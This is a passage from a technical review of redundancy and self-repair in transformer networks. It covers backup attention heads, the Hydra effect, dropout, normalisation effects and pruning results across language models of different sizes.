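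*Effective Does Not Mean Useful* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested attention heads more directly by removing one head and rescaling another in the same layer to undo as much of the resulting change in the output as possible. The substitution score is the fraction of the change that rescaling undoes, so a perfect substitute scores 1. If removal changes the output by 0.10 and the best rescaling reduces this change to 0.07, the score is 0.3.

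They trained GPT-2-style models from scratch at three widths, each on the same amount of text. Every attention head was the same size, so the wider models had more heads.

| Width | Heads per layer | Best substitute among all heads in the layer | Best of two candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 576 | 9 | 0.188 | 0.114 |
| 768 | 12 | 0.213 | 0.124 |
| 1,152 | 18 | 0.252 | 0.133 |

The best available substitute for a head improved by 34% from the narrowest model to the widest. When the choice was limited to two candidates at every width, it improved by 16%. Much of the gain therefore came from having more heads to choose from, rather than from any two heads becoming more alike in function.

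Even in the widest model, the best substitute repaired only about a quarter of the damage, so most heads were far from interchangeable. Some of this repair may not depend on which substitute was chosen, because the experimenters tuned the scale separately for each input. In an image transformer, the best substitutes repaired 37% of the damage, but substitutes chosen at random or by simpler rules repaired 20% to 26%.

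Increasing depth from 12 to 18 layers hardly changed the substitution score, although the model's predictions improved. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that added layers do more independent work than added width. However, they tested substitutes only within the same layer, so they would have missed two layers that do similar work.

They also report that, at a fixed number of parameters, models with fewer, larger heads had lower substitution scores and slightly better predictions. This is weak evidence that redundancy wastes capacity. The difference in redundancy disappears with only two candidates, where the model with 24 small heads per layer scored 0.137 and the one with six large heads scored 0.141.

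In Qwen2.5, a family of open language models, the score with two candidates rose from 0.162 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.275 at 14 billion. These models differ in more than width, but the result suggests that heads can become more replaceable as models grow, even after accounting for the number of heads.

### More data, fewer removable parts

Wider networks may have more surplus because the task stays the same while the network grows. We can test this by keeping the network the same size and giving it more to learn. Wang and Tu trained their standard translation model on random samples of 5, 10, 15 and 20 million English–French sentence pairs. They then removed one sub-layer at a time, as they had when varying dropout.

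| Sentence pairs | BLEU of the intact model |
|---|---|
| 5 million | 39.67 |
| 10 million | 39.94 |
| 15 million | 40.44 |
| 20 million | 40.71 |

With more training data, more of the sub-layers became important and fewer could be removed without much damage. Wang and Tu suggest that a larger dataset contains more patterns, which take more components to learn. Differences in translation quality are unlikely to explain the trend, since BLEU rose by less than 3% from the smallest dataset to the largest.

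The evidence is limited because Wang and Tu show the trend as a heat map without counting the removable sub-layers, and they report only one model for each amount of data. Removing one sub-layer at a time also can't show whether the additional data made unused sub-layers useful or made redundant ones specialise. In a separate check on English–German, they could identify most of the important sub-layers after three or four passes through the data, but not before training. So the random starting weights alone had not determined which sub-layers would be important.

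Together with the image experiments, this suggests that surplus depends on a network's size relative to what it has to learn. A last layer with 512 units had about five clones on CIFAR-10, while one with 8,192 units had none on ImageNet. We therefore can't judge how redundant a network is from its parameter count alone. For a language model, we would also want to know how many tokens it was trained on per parameter.

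The number of units a clone needs also depends on more than the number of training examples. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each have 50,000 training images, but a clone needed about twice as many units on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes. More data should reduce the surplus only if it contains more for the network to learn and the network learns it.

One result seems to show the opposite. Nanda and colleagues compared vision transformers trained on ImageNet with others of the same design trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger dataset. On small new tasks, the models trained on more data had more redundancy in their last layer, by an amount that varied with the task. Training on a wider range of images may produce features that suit these tasks better, so fewer units are enough. The same layer could still be less redundant on the larger dataset it was trained on, but these tests did not measure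 that.

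## Backup heads and self-repair in trained language models

Experiments that vary dropout or width mostly measure how many components a network can lose. In trained language models, researchers have also studied how the remaining components respond when others are removed, and found that some contribute more than before. The researchers who first described this effect suggested that dropout caused it. Later studies tested that explanation, but none compared language models that differed only in dropout.

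### Heads that take over a name

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced how GPT-2 small solves the name task, which is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with "Mary". They sorted 26 attention heads into seven groups. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice, others steer attention away from that name, and three "name movers" attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. Across 100,000 sentences of this kind, the logit of the right name averaged 3.56 higher than that of the wrong one.

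Each group contained several heads, so Wang and colleagues checked for missed copies by removing all three name movers at once. They used mean ablation, replacing each head's output with its average over sentences that had the same grammar but three unrelated names, which preserved the information that a name comes next. The right name's lead fell by only 5%. Other heads were now writing the name to the output, and the researchers called the eight strongest of these backup name movers.

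These eight heads behaved quite differently from one another before the removal. Four closely resembled name movers, two attended equally to both names and copied both, one mostly copied the first mention of John, and one seemed to track the subject of each clause. A head that raises both names equally adds nothing to one name's lead over the other, so it looks inactive on this test even though it is copying names.

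Wang and colleagues hypothesized that GPT-2 small had backup heads because dropout during training had made it robust to parts that fail. They also cautioned that training is unlikely to produce perfectly redundant parts, but that parts can easily look redundant when a test covers only a narrow range of the model's behavior. Suppose one head copies names in stories and another copies names in lists. If both can complete the test sentence, each looks like a spare, although the model needs both.

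### What sets the backups off

Gong and colleagues tested whether the backup heads prevent a larger fall in the lead, since a small fall alone doesn't prove that they do. On their prompts, removing the three name movers reduced the lead by only 0.28 logits, while the eight backup heads' combined contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they removed the name movers again but held the backup heads at their original outputs, the lead fell by another 0.57 logits, which shows that the increased contribution had been limiting the fall.

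The backup heads' contribution grew step by step as more name movers were removed, while that of randomly chosen heads stayed flat. The backups respond to the loss of particular heads, not to damage in general. For comparison, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and in how much their removal disturbed the output. When heads were ranked by how much their contribution grew, a known backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time after the name movers were removed, but only 40% of the time after one of the matched sets was removed.

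Some of the repair comes from heads that suppress the right answer. Wang and colleagues found two heads that lower the logit of whichever name the name movers raise. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied one of them on ordinary text and explained about 77% of its effect with a single rule: if the earlier layers strongly predict a word that has already appeared, the head attends to that word and lowers its logit. For example, after "All's fair in love and", the earlier layers predict a second "love", and the head lowers the logit of that word.

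Once the name movers are gone, there is less of a prediction to suppress, so these heads subtract less. The two of them accounted for 39% of the repair that McDougall and colleagues measured on the name task. The backup heads respond in the opposite way:

| Type of head | While the name movers copy "Mary" | After their removal |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressing head | attends more to "Mary" and lowers its logit | attends less and lowers it less |
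| Backup head | attends less to "Mary" | attends more and raises its logit |

Gupta and colleagues found similar proportions in GPT-2 XL, where released suppression accounted for about a third of the repair, although the two teams measured repair somewhat differently.

It isn't clear what signal the backup heads react to. McDougall and colleagues found a direct link in the weights of GPT-2 small through which a name mover's output turns the backup heads' attention away from names. But when they deleted the part of that output that raises the correct name's logit, most backup heads hardly changed, so some other part of the output must matter more. Gupta and colleagues removed the copying heads' output only from the inputs of selected backup heads. These heads then barely responded, or didn't respond at all, which suggests that most of the signal reaches them through intermediate components.

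This task may also involve more redundancy than the eight backup heads provide. Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads whose removal affected the full model and their 26-head circuit differently. Removing the worst set they found produced a discrepancy of 3.09 logits, 87% of the original lead.

### A model trained without dropout

McGrath and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. The model was trained without any dropout, including the kind that skips whole layers. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", where the answer is baseball. They then removed either all the attention heads or the MLP from one layer at a time, replacing the removed part's output with its output on other prompts. After each removal, they measured how much every later layer contributed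 to the logit of the model's original answer.

If the later layers didn't react, that logit should fall by at least the removed layer's direct effect. For most layers and prompts it fell by less, for two reasons. The first reason is that later attention layers can compensate. In one example, removing the attention heads of layer 18 made those of layer 20 contribute substantially more, while most other attention layers hardly changed. McGrath and colleagues call this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when it lost one. The second reason is that some late MLPs normally lower the logit of the leading answer, and they lowered it less after the removal.

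Together, these responses restored about 70% of the lost logit in the middle layers, where they were strongest. That figure includes both backup by other components and the effect of MLPs that had stopped subtracting from the logit. Attention heads contributed a larger share of the response for removals in earlier layers, but by layer 23 of 32 almost all of it came from those MLPs.

McGrath and colleagues write that their result disproves the dropout hypothesis, but it disproves only the strong version, in which a network needs dropout to develop self-repair. Dropout could still produce more backups, make the repair more complete, or shift the balance from released suppression towards real backups.

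A comparison with GPT-2 small can't settle this, because the two models differ in size, training data and task, and researchers removed three heads from one but whole layers from the other. Wang and Tu trained translation models at several dropout rates and found that higher rates generally made more sub-layers removable, so dropout may well add to a tendency that exists without it.

The result also makes self-repair harder to explain. McGrath and colleagues point out that nobody removes layers from a language model in normal use, so parameters that protect against their removal seem wasted. With dropout, that protection would at least have been useful during training.

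### Repair without a spare part

Rushing and Nanda removed single heads instead of whole layers, and used ordinary text instead of one kind of sentence. They tested models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families, usually on a million tokens, and concentrated on the 2% of tokens where a head's direct effect was largest. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair on average. They don't report which models were trained with dropout, so their results are weak evidence about the dropout hypothesis, but they do show how much repair can happen without any backup.

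The repair was partial and varied widely, even for the same head. When a head was removed, the rest of the network compensated for almost none of its effect on some tokens and overcompensated on others, which improved the prediction. For some heads with large direct effects, the size of the effect had no clear relationship to the damage from removing the head. A single figure, such as 70% of the loss repaired, therefore doesn't describe heads in general.

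Part of the repair came from the final normalisation, whose divisor usually falls after a removal. If S is the divisor before a removal and S′ the divisor afterwards, and no other component responds, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · original logit + (S/S′) · change in direct effect

Suppose the right token has a logit of 10 and a head contributes 0.5 of it. Removing the head shrinks the residual stream slightly, so that S/S′ = 1.02. The first term adds 0.2 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. The formula for self-repair therefore gives 0.19, even though no other component's output has changed.

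Pythia models provide a clean test of whether normalisation alone can produce self-repair. The heads and the MLP in each layer run in parallel, so only the normalisation comes after a head in the last layer. Those heads still showed self-repair. Across models, Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for about 30% of an ablated head's direct effect, though they warn that this figure is rough. To keep a few extreme tokens from dominating the average, they used only the top 2% of tokens and limited the share on each token to between 0 and 100%. An average of 30% could therefore mean that normalisation restored the whole effect on three tokens in ten and little on the rest.

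Normalisation also increases the top answer's lead by less than it increases that answer's logit, because it enlarges the competing logits too. If the runner-up in the example had a logit of 8, rescaling by 1.02 would widen the lead of 2 by only 0.04. This may be why normalisation plays a fairly small part in the name task, where researchers measure the lead of one name over another.

Self-repair also comes from what Rushing and Nanda call anti-erasure. A later component normally subtracts part of an earlier component's contribution, for example 70% of it, and stops when that contribution is removed. Late MLPs do this in Chinchilla, and Rushing and Nanda traced the effect to a small number of neurons. When they removed one head near the end of Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons in each MLP, the neuron that compensated most restored at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases.

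These neurons don't seem to specialise in repair. For one head in Pythia-160M, each neuron ranked among the ten that repaired most on at most 16% of the tokens examined. Many other neurons changed slightly, often in opposite directions.

Backups and anti-erasure can be two settings of the same mechanism. Suppose a later component always adds 0.7 · (T − x), where x is what an earlier head has contributed and T is some target:

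- If T = 0, the later component adds −0.7x, which is Rushing and Nanda's example of erasure.
- If T = 3 and the head contributes 2, the later component adds 0.7. Without the head it adds 2.1, so it behaves like a backup.

Removing the head restores 0.7x in both cases. The amount of repair depends only on how strongly the later component responds, so 70% repair doesn't show whether any component was ready to take over the head's function. Ahmad and colleagues found straight lines of this form, with a constant part and a part that shrinks as the earlier signal grows.

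### Why training might produce the reaction

The usual training loss encourages later components to react in this way, because it penalises too much confidence as well as too little. Suppose that in a certain kind of sentence, one name comes next 90% of the time and another name 10% of the time. The average loss is lowest, at 0.33, when the first name's logit is 2.2 higher than the second's, which gives the first name a probability of 90%. If two heads each add 2.2 to this difference regardless of the other's output, the probability rises to 98.8% and the average loss to 0.45, because the loss is much higher when the second name comes next. Training should then favour a second head that adds less when the first has already contributed, or a third component that subtracts the excess. Either one produces self-repair, with or without dropout.

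Wang and colleagues similarly guessed that the suppressing heads might help the model hedge against large errors. Gupta and colleagues found some evidence for this in six Pythia models. In the four smaller models, the correct name's lead rose above its final value in the middle layers and then fell. They also compared several stages of training in four of the six models and found that suppression was broadly stronger when this overshoot was larger. They propose that suppression develops to correct the overshoot, but they only observed the two changing together, so something else may drive both. The two largest models had no overshoot, weaker suppression and less complete repair.

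Rushing and Nanda discuss a broader version of this idea, the iterative inference hypothesis, in which each layer slightly improves the current guess about the next token. Several heads may be able to do the same job, and the first to do it also leaves a signal that it is done. If someone removes that head, the signal is missing and later heads can do the job instead.

Two observations fit this. In GPT-2 medium, Rushing and Nanda added three times a head's output to its own input. The head's direct effect then fell, as though its contribution were already present. In GPT-2 small, they gave the backup name movers the earlier version of the residual stream that the name movers read, and the backups began to copy names. This second test amounts to deleting every layer in between, so it has the usual problems of ablation.

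If this hypothesis is right, backup name movers are much less wasteful than they appear. They copy names in other kinds of text, so they are useful even when no other head has failed, and their abilities overlap with those of other heads on the test sentences.

Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, found that more training can change which heads act as backups. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small on the name task for up to 100 passes through the data. After three passes, one backup head behaved like a name mover in the intact model, and its direct contribution had risen from 0.4 to 1.8 logits. Other heads began doing jobs that existing heads already did. Although the suppressing heads work against the right answer, they also became stronger and persisted even in the longest runs.

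Chhabra and colleagues also removed whole groups of the original heads. This changed the right name's lead much more in the fine-tuned model than in the original model, so the new heads had not made the old ones dispensable. They used the same training settings in all their runs, so the experiment can't show whether dropout plays a part. Neither Gong and colleagues nor Gupta and colleagues varied dropout either, so recent work has clarified how repair works much more than how it arises in training.

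### Explanations that cover less

McGrath and colleagues mention earlier work by Veit and colleagues (2016) on image classifiers whose layers add to a running total, as a transformer's do. A signal can go through each layer or bypass it, so three layers offer eight routes from input to output, and removing one layer leaves four. Veit and colleagues found that the useful routes were mostly short and that layers often didn't depend on each other, so the network behaved like a collection of shallower ones.

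This is a good explanation of why removing a layer may do little harm, but it doesn't explain self-repair. If the routes were independent votes, the remaining ones would contribute the same amount after a removal as before. Layer 20 in Chinchilla and the backup heads in GPT-2 small contributed more.

McGrath and colleagues suggest another possibility, which they call "natural dropout". If training steps occasionally break a component, a network that still works without it has an advantage during training, even though nothing breaks afterwards. They describe this as a conjecture, and there is no direct evidence for it. Breakages would also have to be fairly common to have much effect. The dropout penalty is proportional to p/(1−p), so if each component failed independently in one step out of a thousand, the pressure to spread work across components would be about a hundredth of that from dropout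 at a rate of 0.1. Researchers could test the idea by searching the saved checkpoints of a training run for components that suddenly stop working, then checking whether backups appear in later checkpoints.

Self-repair could also be a side effect of ablation. The role of normalisation led Rushing and Nanda, who had first assumed that self-repair was purposeful, to suspect that many cases are "uninteresting consequences of throwing the model off-distribution". Such side effects probably don't fully explain the behaviour of the backup name movers. When Gong and colleagues repeated their removals with the normalisation divisors fixed at their original values, the backup heads kept about 80% of their growth in importance, while average growth among the other heads fell below zero.

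Gupta and colleagues also found repair after milder damage. In Pythia-410M, they stored the weights of ten copying heads in a deliberately crude 4-bit format, which left the heads active but less effective. The heads' direct contribution to the correct name's lead fell by 1.70 logits, but the lead itself fell by only 0.54. Heads weakened this way did not occur in training either, but they are closer to normal operation than heads that output zeros.

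### Heads that seem to have no backup

Rushing and Nanda observe informally that the network doesn't seem to repair the loss of previous-token heads and induction heads. A previous-token head passes information about each token to the position after it. An induction head uses that information to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. Rushing and Nanda suggest that such jobs may be so basic that the model has dedicated heads for them, while other jobs may take too many steps for several heads to do them in turn.

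If the observation is right, it weakens the dropout hypothesis. Dropout applies equally to all heads, so it should give the most protection to the ones the model uses most. The loss-based explanation predicts the opposite pattern, because under it training encourages components to respond to how strongly the model already favours an answer. Name movers raise that answer's logit directly, whereas previous-token heads work mainly by feeding other heads. Alternatively, dropout may favour backups for both, but the drawbacks of duplicating a job that involves several heads may outweigh the benefits, as they seemed to in the small networks that Proca and colleagues trained.

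However, the observation itself is uncertain. Rushing and Nanda measured the repair of direct effects, which could miss repair of anything a head does through other heads. In a small test on GPT-Neo, Arthur Conmy removed one of several heads that acted as induction heads, and the others seemed to compensate. Gong and colleagues also removed sets of induction heads and of heads that detect repeated tokens. They then compared how much each remaining head contributed to the repair with how much its importance had grown. The two rankings agreed in 11 of 12 tests, which also covered name movers and the heads that steer attention away from the wrong name. The agreement was weak, with an average rank correlation of 0.12, but some repair apparently occurred.

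A comparison of models trained with and without dropout would therefore be more informative if it covered several kinds of head. If dropout creates backups in general, the model trained with it should lose less performance when induction heads and previous-token heads are removed, as well as when name movers are. A difference only for heads that write directly to the prediction would suggest that dropout is probably strengthening a form of compensation that minimizing the loss already encourages.

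## Removing parts from small and large language models

A larger language model has more attention heads, neurons and layers, so we might expect it to lose more of them without performing worse. This could be because more of its components are idle, because each contributes less, or because the remaining ones compensate more for those removed. Experiments on models of different sizes often don't separate these explanations, partly because it isn't obvious how much to remove from each model for a fair comparison.

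### What to hold equal

The simplest way to compare small and large models is to remove the same number of parts from each. Suppose a small model has 100 heads and a large one has 1,000, and in each model all the heads contribute equally to a lead of 4 logits for the right answer. Each head contributes 0.04 logits in the small model and 0.004 in the large one, so removing ten heads takes away 10% of the small model's lead and 1% of the large model's. The large model keeps more of its lead only because we removed a smaller fraction of its heads.

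In real models, heads contribute unequally, so removing the same number of heads can do very different amounts of damage. In each of six language models, Gupta and colleagues removed the ten copying heads with the largest direct contributions. Those contributions totaled 1.3 logits in one model and 3.7 in another.

Removing the same fraction of each model creates a different problem, because the models may use different fractions of their heads. Suppose the small model uses 80 of its 100 heads, while the large one uses 400 of its 1,000. If we remove the least useful half of each, the small model loses 30 heads that it uses and the large model loses none. The large model withstands pruning better because a larger share of its heads is idle, even though each of the 400 it uses may be indispensable.

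*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) uses a toy model of attention to show when this idle share should grow. In a layer with H heads and a task with F hidden features, about H − F heads were removable, which leaves roughly one head per feature. With 20 heads and 5 features, about 15 heads (75%) can be removed. Doubling only the heads raises the removable share to 35 out of 40 (88%), while doubling both heads and features leaves it at 75%. So a larger model should tolerate the loss of a larger fraction only if it has grown faster than the number of features it has learned.

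The third option is to remove heads from each model until the direct effects of the removed heads add up to the same number of logits. This shows how much of the lost contribution the rest of the network restores. It doesn't show how easily pruning causes a loss of that size, and it leaves out the effects that the removed heads had through other heads.

### Pruning attention heads

In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) tested a large English–French translation model. Its encoder, the part that reads the source sentence, has six layers of 16 attention heads. When they zeroed one encoder head at a time, only 8 of the 96 removals changed the BLEU score significantly, and four of those improved it.

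Most layers also worked about as well with a single head as with all 16. The clearest exception was the last layer in which the decoder, the part that produces the translation, attends to the source sentence. Keeping only that layer's best head lowered BLEU by 13.56 points, from 36.05 to 22.49.

Michel and colleagues then removed heads from the whole model, starting with those that seemed least important. They could remove about 20% of the translation model's heads, or 40% of the heads in a version of BERT fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, without noticeable harm. Beyond that, performance dropped sharply. Far fewer heads could therefore be removed together than the single removals suggested. Some of the seemingly unimportant heads must have either been redundant or made small contributions that added up.

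Parts of the model also differ widely in how much pruning they tolerate, which the 20% figure doesn't show. When Michel and colleagues pruned only the encoder's heads, BLEU was still around 30 after they removed 80% of them, but translation failed when they pruned only the heads that connect the decoder to the source sentence and removed more than 60%.

*Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) reports much heavier pruning, but the model was trained further as heads were removed. The researchers took a trained English–Russian translation model, gave every encoder head a gate that could switch it off, and continued training the encoder with a penalty for each open gate, keeping the decoder fixed. With 10 of the 48 encoder heads left, BLEU was within 0.15 points of the full model's score. On film and television subtitles, an easier task, four heads were enough to stay within 0.25 points.

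As gates closed, some functions moved to other heads. For example, heads that had attended to neighbouring words also began to track grammatical relations. The result shows how few heads an encoder needs after more training, but not how many the original encoder could have worked without.

In their review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) conclude from both studies that a model can lose most of its attention heads without catastrophic harm. That fits the model that continued training, but Michel and colleagues found that without further training, they had to keep most heads.

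Neither study compares models of different sizes. BERT could lose a larger share of its heads than the translation model, but the two models have different designs and tasks, so this is weak evidence about the effect of size.

The number of removable heads can also change during training, while the model's size stays the same. Michel and colleagues pruned a smaller German–English model at different points in its training. After one or two passes through the data, the damage grew in proportion to the number of heads removed, which suggests that all the heads were about equally important. From the tenth pass onwards, the model kept 85% to 90% of its BLEU score after losing up to 40% of its heads, because training had made it depend mainly on some of them.

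### Removing half of the weights

The best-known evidence that larger models withstand pruning better comes from *SparseGPT* (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023). They removed individual weights instead of whole components, from models with up to 176 billion parameters. Their method processes the network one layer at a time. It runs sample text through the layer, sets the weights that matter least to zero, and adjusts the remaining ones to keep the layer's output as close as possible to the original. It does not retrain the network as a whole.

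Frantar and Alistarh compared this with magnitude pruning, which deletes the smallest weights and leaves the others unchanged. They used OPT, a family of open language models, and removed half of the weights in each layer. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text, where lower is better.

| Parameters | Intact model | Half removed, no adjustment | Half removed, others adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
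| 125 million | 27.66 | 193 | 36.85 |
| 1.3 billion | 14.62 | 17,000 | 17.46 |
| 6.7 billion | 10.86 | 969 | 11.55 |
| 13 billion | 10.13 | 12,000 | 11.17 |
| 66 billion | 9.34 | 4,200 | 9.32 |
| 175 billion | 8.35 | 43,000 | 8.21 |

With adjustment, perplexity rose by 33% in the smallest model and 6% in the 6.7-billion-parameter model, and it didn't rise in the two largest. The trend has exceptions, since perplexity rose more in the 13-billion-parameter model than in the 6.7-billion-parameter one. Frantar and Alistarh speculate that larger models are easier to prune because they are overparameterized, but they leave this for others to test.

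Without adjustments to the remaining weights, every model failed, and the larger ones generally failed sooner. The largest could lose only about 10% of its weights before its predictions got much worse, compared with up to 60% when the method adjusted the rest. These results show that in a larger model it is easier to find new values for half the weights that work as well as the full set, but not that larger models cope better with losing weights in general.

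Suppose a unit adds up two inputs that are always equal, with a weight of 1 on each. Deleting the first weight halves the unit's output, but also changing the second weight to 2 restores the original output. With the trained weights, the output depends on both inputs even though they carry the same information. In a wider layer, each unit has more inputs whose weights can be adjusted to compensate for a deletion, which may be why the adjustment works better in large models.

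In Chen and colleagues' substitution test, attention heads in the larger Qwen2.5 models were easier to replace by rescaling another head. But as with the previous result, the experimenters made the adjustment, so neither result shows what the network does without one.

Models of similar size can differ greatly in how much pruning harms them. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) used Wanda to prune two models with about one billion parameters each. Wanda scores each weight by its size and the typical strength of its input, and doesn't adjust the weights it keeps. Removing half of the weights raised the perplexity of Llama 3.2 1B from 17.7 to 53.1, and that of Gemma 3 1B from 64.2 to 34,020.

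Which pruning method works better can depend on the model. Wanda did far less damage than magnitude pruning to Llama at 50% sparsity, but more damage to Gemma at 30%. Comparing models of different sizes therefore requires using the same model family and pruning method, and the result may not hold for other families.

### Removing neurons and layers

Removing whole neurons or layers is closer to the ablations that researchers use to study redundancy. In *COMPACT*, Kwek and Yin (2025) removed rare tokens from the vocabularies of several language models and deleted the MLP neurons that were least active on the remaining tokens. They then compared the models on seven tests without retraining them. Six were multiple-choice, and the seventh was GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that the model has to answer with a written solution.

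With about 35% of its parameters gone, Llama 3.1 8B kept 63.5% of its average score and Llama 3.1 70B kept 80.2%. These percentages are misleading, because guessing at random gives an average of 28.6 points on these tests. That is 41% of the intact 8B model's score, and 36% of the 70B model's. A fairer measure counts only the points above chance:

share kept = (pruned score − 28.6) / (intact score − 28.6)

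For the 8B model, this is (43.8 − 28.6) / (69.0 − 28.6), or 38%. The same calculation for the three Llama models that Kwek and Yin tested gives:

| Model | 10% removed | 20% removed | 35% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 92% | 72% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85% | 66% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 98% | 90% | 69% |

The 70B model clearly withstands pruning best, but the 8B model does slightly worse than the 1B model at every level. This may be partly because the 1B model had fewer points to lose on the hardest tests. Before pruning, it solved only 5.4% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 51.6% for the 8B model. The vocabulary also makes up a larger share of a small model's parameters, so this method can remove more of it without touching the parts that do most of the computation.

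Other methods did more damage. With about 35% removed, three of them left the 8B model with an average of 33 or 34 points, barely above chance. Two of these, ShortGPT and LaCo, remove whole layers. The third, SliceGPT, removes rows and columns from the weight matrices. The larger 70B model did better with both ShortGPT and SliceGPT, scoring 57.4 and 41.3 points respectively.

One possible reason large models can lose whole layers and still perform well is that each layer changes the residual stream only slightly. *Model Hemorrhage and the Robustness Limits of Large Language Models* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives this explanation and cites earlier work in which Llama-2-70B kept a high score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, after losing 40% of its layers. If the same overall change is spread over 80 layers instead of 20, skipping one matters less. Single layers would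 then be less important in deeper models even if no layer could substitute for another.

### Choosing an answer and writing one

A pruned model can be much worse than its MMLU score suggests. When Kwek and Yin used ShortGPT to remove about 36% of Llama 3.1 70B, its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, fell only from 75.2 to 71.2, but its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that the model must solve without answer options, fell from 80.6 to zero.

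He, Sun and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in Mistral-7B-Instruct, a model with about 7 billion parameters (*Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies*).

| Version of the model | Multiple-choice average | Average when writing answers |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 69.3 | 22.3 |
| Without eight attention layers | 69.8 | 13.2 |
| Without eight MLP layers | 64.3 | 0.8 |

Judged by multiple choice alone, the eight attention layers would look idle.

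He et al. give two main reasons why pruning harms writing more than multiple-choice performance. In a multiple-choice test, the model compares a few options once, whereas writing takes many steps, and each token becomes part of the input for the next step. If pruning caused a serious error at 1% of tokens, a 200-token solution would be free of serious errors only 13% of the time.

The other reason is that small changes in logits can cause large changes in probability. If the only two candidate tokens have logits of 10 and 9, the model chooses the first 73% of the time. If pruning changes both logits to 9.5, that probability drops to 50%, although neither logit has changed by more than about 6%. He and colleagues found that removing a layer usually changed the direction of the final vector and of the logits very little, but often changed the probabilities much more.

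Their results include no comparison between model sizes, but they affect how we should read the comparisons that exist, because perplexity has the same weakness as multiple choice. It measures each prediction after the real preceding text, so the model's own errors never build up. The near-perfect results for pruned OPT-175B come from perplexity and short tests of this kind, and the same pruned model might do worse at writing long answers.

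### The same damage in six models

These comparisons all remove a fixed share of each model, so they can't measure how much of the lost work other components take over. Gupta and colleagues measured this directly by holding the lost contribution equal. They used six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same text in the same order.

All six models could complete the sentences about Mary and John from earlier experiments almost perfectly. Before any parts were removed, the right name's logit was on average 3.95 to 5.05 higher than the wrong name's, depending on the model. This comparison therefore mostly avoids the large differences in skill that complicate the pruning comparisons.

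In each model, Gupta and colleagues zeroed the copying heads one after another, starting with the head that contributed most. At every stage, they split up the harm in the same way as for GPT-2 XL:

H = D − R − B − N

Here H is the fall in the lead, D is the removed contribution (the deficit), R is the released suppression, B is the net response of all other heads and MLPs, and N is the normalisation change.

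Removing whole heads rarely gives the same deficit in every model, so they estimated the harm at a deficit of 0.5 logits by interpolating between the nearest stages of removal. For example, if removing three heads gives a deficit of 0.4 and a harm of 0.1, and removing four gives 0.6 and 0.2, the estimated harm at 0.5 is 0.15.

At this deficit of 0.5 logits, the smallest model's R, B and N added up to a repair of about 0.55 logits, so the right name's lead ended about 0.05 logits higher than before. In the largest model, the rest of the network restored only about a quarter of the deficit, leaving about 0.38 logits lost.

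Gupta and colleagues ran a second test on 2,000 new sentences to see where the repair came from. They set the removals to produce a deficit of about 0.8 logits, then measured each part of the response. The table leaves out the MLPs and the normalisation, which together contributed between −0.04 and 0.15 logits.

| Parameters | Deficit (D) | Released suppression (R) | Net response of other heads | Harm (H) | Share repaired |
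|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.797 | 0.583 | 0.171 | −0.067 | 108% |
| 1 billion | 0.795 | −0.045 | 1.106 | −0.226 | 128% |
| 1.4 billion | 0.756 | 0.003 | 0.754 | −0.027 | 104% |
| 2.8 billion | 0.888 | 0.167 | 0.093 | 0.476 | 46% |
| 6.9 billion | 0.829 | 0.106 | 0.068 | 0.561 | 32% |
| 12 billion | 0.851 | 0.076 | 0.071 | 0.581 | 32% |

The decline is abrupt. The three smaller models repaired all of the damage, but the three larger ones repaired less than half. Among the smaller models, the 410-million-parameter one relied mainly on released suppression, while the next two relied almost entirely on increased contributions from other heads.

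Removing parts releases less suppression in the largest model because its suppressing heads have a weaker effect to begin with. In the intact models, these heads reduced the correct name's lead by about 1.1 logits at 410 million parameters but only about 0.2 at 12 billion.

Gupta and colleagues counted how many of the other heads were needed to account for 90% of the positive response, which is the sum of the increases, ignoring the decreases. The 1-billion-parameter model needed one head and the 12-billion-parameter model needed 34, but the net response of all the heads was 1.106 logits in the smaller model and 0.071 in the larger one.

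These 34 heads still reduced the harm. When Gupta and colleagues held them at their original outputs, the harm rose by about 0.30 logits, much more than the net response of 0.071. Other heads may have cancelled most of the 34 heads' contribution. If they subtracted 0.23 logits, the net response would be 0.07. Gupta and colleagues have not tested whether such cancellation explains the difference between sizes.

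In the 1-billion-parameter model, by contrast, holding the one main responder, a backup head, fixed raised the harm by only 0.10 logits, although the heads' net response had been more than ten times as large. When Gupta and colleagues also held the suppressing heads fixed, the harm rose to 0.815 logits, slightly more than the deficit. This suggests that the suppressing heads suppressed less when the backup head couldn't respond, so one form of repair replaced the other.

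### How far the result extends

Storing the copying heads' weights in a crude 4-bit format produced a similar trend. The share of the lost contribution that reached the output rose from 55% in the smallest Pythia model to 91% in the largest, with some variation in between. Two of the middle models did not reach a deficit of 0.5 logits in this test, so the comparison is less exact.

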